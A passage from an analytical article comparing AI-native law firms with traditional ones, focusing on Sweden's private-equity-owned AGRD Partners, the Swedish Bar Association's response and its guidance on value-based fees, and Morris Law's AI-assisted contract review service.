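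That advantage is largest in work where the important terms are private and clients fight over them. It is much smaller for a standard software contract, because general AI models were trained on thousands of public examples. In its marketing, Kirkland describes existing legal AI tools as suitable for "common, straightforward legal tasks", which fits much of what General Legal sells.

Firms can also lose their advantage to their technology suppliers. Dom Conte, whose company Purple builds AI tools for law firms, warns that firms have shown suppliers such as Harvey and Legora how legal work is done and may be helping to create their own competitors. He has a product to sell, but contracts between firms and suppliers suggest that the firms take the risk seriously. Kirkland does not allow its outside partners to sell the technology they build for it. Freshfields' agreement with Anthropic, however,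 allows Anthropic to sell the resulting products to rival firms, and AI-native firms might eventually buy them.

Large firms also differ in how much capital they have. Polsinelli, an American firm, uses Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and ChatGPT with some customization, and its chief operating officer told Bloomberg Government, "We're not a tech shop." A firm like that is better known than General Legal but has no great technical lead over it.

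A well-known name does not guarantee careful use of AI. In the weeks before Kirkland's announcement, a London court reprimanded Pinsent Masons for false submissions based on AI, and Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that a bankruptcy filing contained several AI hallucinations, according to Global Legal Post. Both firms have many other clients and a long record of good work. A two-year-old firm that made the same mistake could lose most of its business. Partly for that reason, some cautious general counsel might expect a new firm to check its work more carefully, while others might refuse to hire it.

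The new firms' best advantage is that faster work does not reduce their income, since they never depended on selling hours. Large firms do depend on selling hours, and until recently they had little reason to change. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) reports that revenue at more than 200 firms grew by 11.3% in the first nine months of 2025, while demand grew by only 1.9%. Most of the revenue growth came from a 9.6% rise in hourly rates.

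AI-native firms could threaten that income without winning the most difficult matters. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Enabled Firms’ Unbundled Offerings to Split the Legal Market* (2026) argues that these firms want high-volume, repetitive work, which has long been a major source of profit for traditional firms. If clients sent this work elsewhere and kept their usual firms for negotiations and disputes, partners would lose many of the associate hours that add to their profits. The mixture of fees Rusanow expects would have a similar effect even if no client left, because routine work would have a fixed price that clients could compare with an AI-native firm's.

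However, clients have a reason to keep all the work on a deal at one firm. When a client buys a company, the lawyer negotiating the price needs to know about the risky contract that another lawyer found during due diligence. Splitting the work between two firms adds briefings and makes it less clear who is responsible if something gets lost between them. The saving on document review may not outweigh these drawbacks when the deal is worth billions and the legal bill is a tiny part of the cost.

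A bank can also use an AI-native firm's price to negotiate with its usual firm. If Morgan Stanley received a credible $20,000 bid for work its usual firm priced at $50,000, it could show the usual firm the bid and ask for a reduction. This works only if the usual firm believes the bank might switch, and it has good reason to doubt that while few large companies are switching.

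## What Swedish firms and the Swedish Bar Association are doing

In Realtid's October article, Colliander sees AGRD Partners, a group of business law firms, as a clear Swedish counterpart to the American AI firms. A private equity firm owns most of AGRD, and its lawyers had to give up their professional title when they joined. This is a big change in who owns Swedish law firms, but new ownership doesn't require a firm to charge fixed prices or have AI write its first drafts.

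### What the title advokat protects

Chapter 8 of the Swedish Code of Judicial Procedure reserves the title advokat for members of the Swedish Bar Association, and courts can fine anyone else who uses it. The association admits lawyers who have a law degree and several years of practice and have passed its examination. Its guiding rules on good professional conduct (VRGA) cover confidentiality, conflicts of interest and fees.

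The law protects the title advokat but leaves most legal work open to everyone. Anyone in Sweden may charge for drafting contracts or advising on the sale of a company. People without the title can also represent clients in court if the court finds them suitable, though criminal courts normally appoint only an advokat as public defender. A business lawyer who gives up the title can therefore keep doing nearly all the same work, whereas an American lawyer who gave up a licence could not.

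Chapter 8 also bars advokater from practising through a company with anyone but other advokater, unless the association's board makes an exception. Like the American ban, this rule is meant to keep an outside owner's interest in profit from influencing a lawyer's advice. Legal Futures' *PE in the law expands to Sweden* adds that the Bar Association regulates individual lawyers rather than firms. A firm that wants a private equity owner must therefore have all its advokater resign.

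### AGRD Partners

Six business law firms (Allié, Born, Morris Law, Next, Synch and TM & Partners) formed AGRD Partners in August 2025. Its majority owner is a fund run by Axcel, a Nordic private equity firm that has raised more than €4.3 billion. *Financing of Axcel's launch of AGRD Partners* (2025), a page by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that advised on the deal, is dated 19 August. The six firms had around 250 professionals in eight offices, which made AGRD one of the ten largest legal businesses in Sweden by revenue, according to Legal Futures. Around 130 lawyers had to leave the Bar Association, according to Colliander.

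These lawyers gave up a title but stayed at their firms. Each firm kept its name and still runs its own practice, while the group handles joint work on technology, training and new services. Partners also reinvested in the group, so they gain if it grows. Maria-Pia Hope, who used to run the large Swedish firm Vinge, chaired AGRD at first and is now its chief executive.

Hope says AI is a main reason the group exists. In Legal Futures' *PE-backed Swedish law firm group eyes UK expansion*, she says that mid-sized firms struggle to keep up with AI and legal technology, and that they lack expertise as well as money. A larger group can divide the expense among more partners. If a software team cost 15 million kronor a year, a firm with seven partners would pay more than 2 million per partner, while a group with 75 partners would pay 200,000. But Hope does not say how much of Axcel's money has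 gone into AI, and a group this size could also save on offices, recruitment and administration.

AGRD has bought at least five more firms since.

| Firm | Joined | What it brought | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wigge | Early 2026 | Eight partners; deals, finance and real estate | The Global Legal Post |
| Bokwall Rislund | Early 2026 | Seven partners; competition law and public procurement | The Global Legal Post |
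| BBA//Fjeldco | 2026 | AGRD's first firm outside Sweden, in Iceland | Distill Intelligence |
| Moll Wendén | May 2026 | Business law | Solicitors Journal |
| Ascente Law | By October 2026 | Full-service firm in Malmö, strong in patent disputes | Solicitors Journal |

The first two purchases brought AGRD to 75 partners, according to The Global Legal Post's *PE-backed AGRD Partners expands Swedish footprint, sets sights on UK* (2026), so the original six firms must have had about 60. Distill Intelligence's *AGRD launches legal tech programme for law students* reports the purchase in Iceland and the appointment of David Patient, a former managing partner of the British firm Travers Smith, to AGRD's board. Hope wants to expand into the rest of the Nordic region and then Britain, where the rules make it easier to invest in law firms.

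Solicitors Journal's *AGRD Partners expands with Ascente Law* (2026) reports that Ascente was AGRD's largest investment of 2026. Ascente was the Malmö office of Setterwalls, a long-established Swedish firm, until it broke away. Its managing partner, Marc Tullgren, said AGRD "matches our pace on technology". This is the nearest Swedish parallel to the American departures, because a whole team of senior lawyers left a well-known firm and gave technology as a reason. But they joined a group of conventional practices with a new kind of owner, and Tullgren's comment comes from the announcement of the sale.

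### What clients lose and keep

Clients lose some legal protection for what they tell their lawyer. An advokat has a statutory duty of confidentiality, and under chapter 36 of the Code of Judicial Procedure a court generally cannot make an advokat testify about a client's secrets. AGRD's lawyers instead follow a code of conduct that the group wrote. In a debate article relayed by Johansson (2026) in *AGRD*, Hope and the group's general counsel, Mikael Östman, call the protection of client information fundamental and add that in some assignments, such as representing a client in court, secrecy follows directly from the law.

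Their example leaves out most business advice. Suppose a company buys a competitor with an AGRD lawyer's help, and the seller sues two years later. The lawyers who represent the company in the lawsuit have legal protection whether or not they are advokater. The AGRD lawyer may have to testify about the advice, because a private code of conduct cannot release a witness from the duty to answer. The difference hardly matters for a routine supplier contract, but it is serious for a client who expects a dispute.

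Clients also can no longer complain to the Bar Association's disciplinary committee, which can warn, fine or expel an advokat. They can still sue for damages, and AGRD can discipline or dismiss a lawyer who breaks its code. But unlike the Bar Association, AGRD earns money from the lawyers it would have to punish.

AGRD has kept an important kind of work, advising on stock exchange listings. Hope told Legal Futures that Nasdaq Stockholm used to let only Bar Association members work on listings, but changed the rule so AGRD's firms could continue. She said the exchange welcomed more competition but cared that the group had a code of conduct. If she is right, a demanding institution has accepted the code as good enough for listing work, though Nasdaq is concerned with the quality of that work rather than with clients' secrets.

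Hope also says that the firms' loss of clients since leaving the Bar Association has been "extremely minimal" and that press coverage has brought new ones. She argues that clients choose a lawyer they know and trust. This is plausible because each firm kept its name and most of its people, but Hope gives no figures and is trying to persuade more firms to join. Companies may also wait until a long matter ends before they change lawyers, so the member firms' revenue over several years would be a better test.

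### The Bar Association's working group

The Bar Association responded to AGRD by setting up a working group on business law. Emil Andersson, the association's vice-chair and a partner at the law firm Delphi, leads the group. Gräsberg (2026), in *Efter AGRD* ("After AGRD"), does not name the other members. In June 2026 the association's board approved four tasks for the group.

The group will propose how value-based pricing can fit within the VRGA rules, and how advokater can better explain to clients the value of their duty of confidentiality. It will also consider wider use of clients' informed consent, which could let a firm act where a conflict of interest would otherwise stop it. Swedish business law firms want this because foreign firms and legal consultants compete with them under looser rules. The group will also review the conflict rules for recruiting junior lawyers and interns.

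Its remaining task is to work out how far law firms may sell AI tools and which of these businesses count as an advokat's practice. The law firm Fylgia has already worked with the technology entrepreneur Jens Nylander to develop an AI service for handling creditors' claims in bankruptcies, and it plans several more, according to Johansson (2026), in *Advokatbyråer borde vara bäst på att ta fram AI-lösningar* ("Law firms should be best at developing AI solutions"). Eriksson (2026), in *AG Advokat och Brickanta slår sina påsar ihop* ("AG Advokat and Brickanta join forces"), reports that the firm AG Advokat has partnered with an AI company to improve risk management and communication in construction projects.

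The classification matters because an advokat's duties apply to whatever counts as part of the law practice. If a firm sold a contract-checking tool to 500 companies and each counted as a client, it would have to check each one for conflicts with the other 499. If none were clients, the firm could sell the tool like any software company, but customers might wrongly assume that an advokat's duty of confidentiality covered what they uploaded.

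### The October guidance on fees

The Bar Association has gone furthest on pricing. On 1 October 2026, two weeks before Realtid's article, its board adopted guidance that accepts value-based fees in business law. Colliander mentions only that the working group will examine the question. Gräsberg (2026) reports in *Samfundet* that the board saw no need to change the rules, because they already leave considerable room for fees not based only on time. It is unclear whether Andersson's group drafted the guidance, but the guidance covers much of the group's first task. No results on the other three tasks appear to be public.

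The VRGA rules require a reasonable fee, based on factors including the difficulty and importance of the work, the lawyer's skill, the result and the time spent. But the disciplinary committee has often given time considerable weight, as the advokat Fohlin (2026) points out in *AI och arvodet* ("AI and the fee"). A firm that charged a fixed price and finished quickly could therefore worry about a complaint. The guidance reduces that worry by stating that a fee does not become unreasonable just because AI made the work faster. If the parties have agreed on a price that does not depend on time, the lawyer need not report the hours.

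According to Fohlin, the suitable arrangements include:

- hourly billing with one rate for work done with AI and another for work led by a lawyer
- a subscription or retainer
- a fixed or capped fee
- a basic fee with an extra payment for results or efficiency

In the hypothetical example where AI cuts a task from ten hours to three, a Swedish firm that had agreed on a fixed $5,000 fee could normally keep all of it, provided that the importance of the work and the lawyer's skill still justified it. The guidance does not change existing hourly agreements, so clients with those agreements get the saving. It also does not apply to publicly funded work such as criminal defence.

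The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion, by contrast, warns that an unchanged flat fee may become unreasonable. Both associations require fees to be reasonable, so they might well judge the same bill alike. But the Swedish guidance gives a firm more confidence that it can keep the savings from its investment in AI. The Swedish board considers that the skill needed to use AI well can be a reason not to lower the fee.

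Whether clients benefit will depend on competition. Fohlin expects lower prices for standard work and possibly higher hourly rates for the most experienced lawyers. He says hourly billing is the most common arrangement in Sweden and that clients often ask for it. Fixed fees and subscriptions existed there before AI, but he thinks they complemented hourly billing rather than being a real alternative to it.

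### How many Swedish firms use AI

Colliander reports that 89% of partners at Swedish firms say their firm uses AI in legal work to some extent, up from 70% a year earlier. Colliander credits these figures to the news site Dagens PS but doesn't say who ran the survey or how many partners answered. The rise is believable, given how quickly American firms have adopted the same tools, but readers can't judge the survey's quality without those details.

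The phrase "to some extent" also covers a firm where one lawyer sometimes uses a chatbot to summarise a judgment. The figure is a share of partners, not of firms. If one firm with 50 partners used AI and ten lawyers who practise alone did not, 83% of the partners would report using it, but only one of the 11 firms would be using it.

The Bar Association is encouraging small firms to catch up. In 2026 it negotiated discounted terms for its members with seven suppliers, according to *Advokatsamfundet satsar mer på AI med tre nya avtal* ("The Bar Association invests more in AI with three new agreements") (Colliander, 2026). The agreements with Legora, Juno, JP Infonet and Blendow Lexnova came in February, and those with Arkivia, Blendow-Noxtua and Vesence on 30 September. The association says its own lawyers have tested and approved the three newest tools. Its secretary general, Mia Edwall Insulander,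 has argued that individual lawyers find it hard to tell substance from marketing when the technology changes so fast.

These seven products help lawyers do their existing jobs, so a firm could buy all of them without becoming AI-native. Vesence, for example, checks documents and emails for inconsistencies and formal errors before they go to the client, but it does not write contracts.

### How well Realtid's comparison holds up

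Like the American firms, AGRD has outside money and was created partly because of AI. Hope, like Mike Schmidtberger at Norm Law, led a large traditional firm before taking charge of a new venture. But AGRD is a group of existing firms with a new owner, and there is no public evidence that AI does the first pass of their work or that they generally charge fixed prices. In August 2026, AGRD was on the Financial Times shortlist for an innovative business model award, according to Johansson (2026), in *AGRD hyllas internationellt för sin innovativa affärsmodell* ("AGRD praised internationally for its innovative business model"). The nomination is not evidence of either practice, since a business model can be innovative because of its ownership alone.

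The 130 resignations also differ from the American moves. Johnson left one firm for another, while the Swedish lawyers kept their colleagues, clients and offices but gave up a title because their firms wanted an investor that the rules did not allow. In most American states, the investor would have had to buy into a separate service company instead.

Henrik Dock, managing partner of the leading Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling, told Dagens Juridik that it would be very unfortunate if business law moved from the Bar Association's members to start-ups that give AI advice, firms owned by private equity, or British and American firms. He thus treats AI start-ups and firms owned by private equity as separate competitors, a distinction that Realtid's article misses. AGRD is owned by private equity.

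No Swedish firm appears to have built its whole practice on AI first drafts and fixed prices, although a small or new one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest match is a single service from Morris Law, one of AGRD's founding members. The firm's undated brochure, *Smarter contract review*, describes three phases, each at a fixed price.

In the first phase, Morris Law studies the client's contract templates, policies and commercial aims and uses them to write a rule book, which also states when a question must go to someone more senior. The firm then converts the rule book into instructions for its AI system. In the second phase, the firm checks each incoming contract against those instructions and sends the client a short report on the risks. The client decides what to do about them, and in the third phase Morris Law drafts a first round of changes.

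| | Omnilex's law firm | AGRD Partners | Morris Law's contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | AI | No group-wide method known | AI-assisted, using the client's own rules |
| Price | Agreed in writing before work begins | No group-wide policy known | Fixed for each phase; negotiation charged separately as it proceeds |
| Outside investors | Yes, in the Swiss company | Axcel, as majority owner | Axcel, through AGRD |
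| How the lawyers came | Its American head left Goodwin | Whole firms joined | Through the existing firm |

Because the service needs a rule book, it suits companies with many similar contracts. A company with two a year would be unlikely to pay for the first phase. The brochure gives no prices and invites clients to ask for a quote, so Morris Law would fail Matt Pollins's test of a published price list. The brochure also doesn't specify how closely a lawyer reads each risk report before the client gets it.

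Morris Law bears less of the risk of a long negotiation than General Legal does, because its fixed price for changes covers only the first round. It charges for further negotiation help on a running account, which usually means by the hour.
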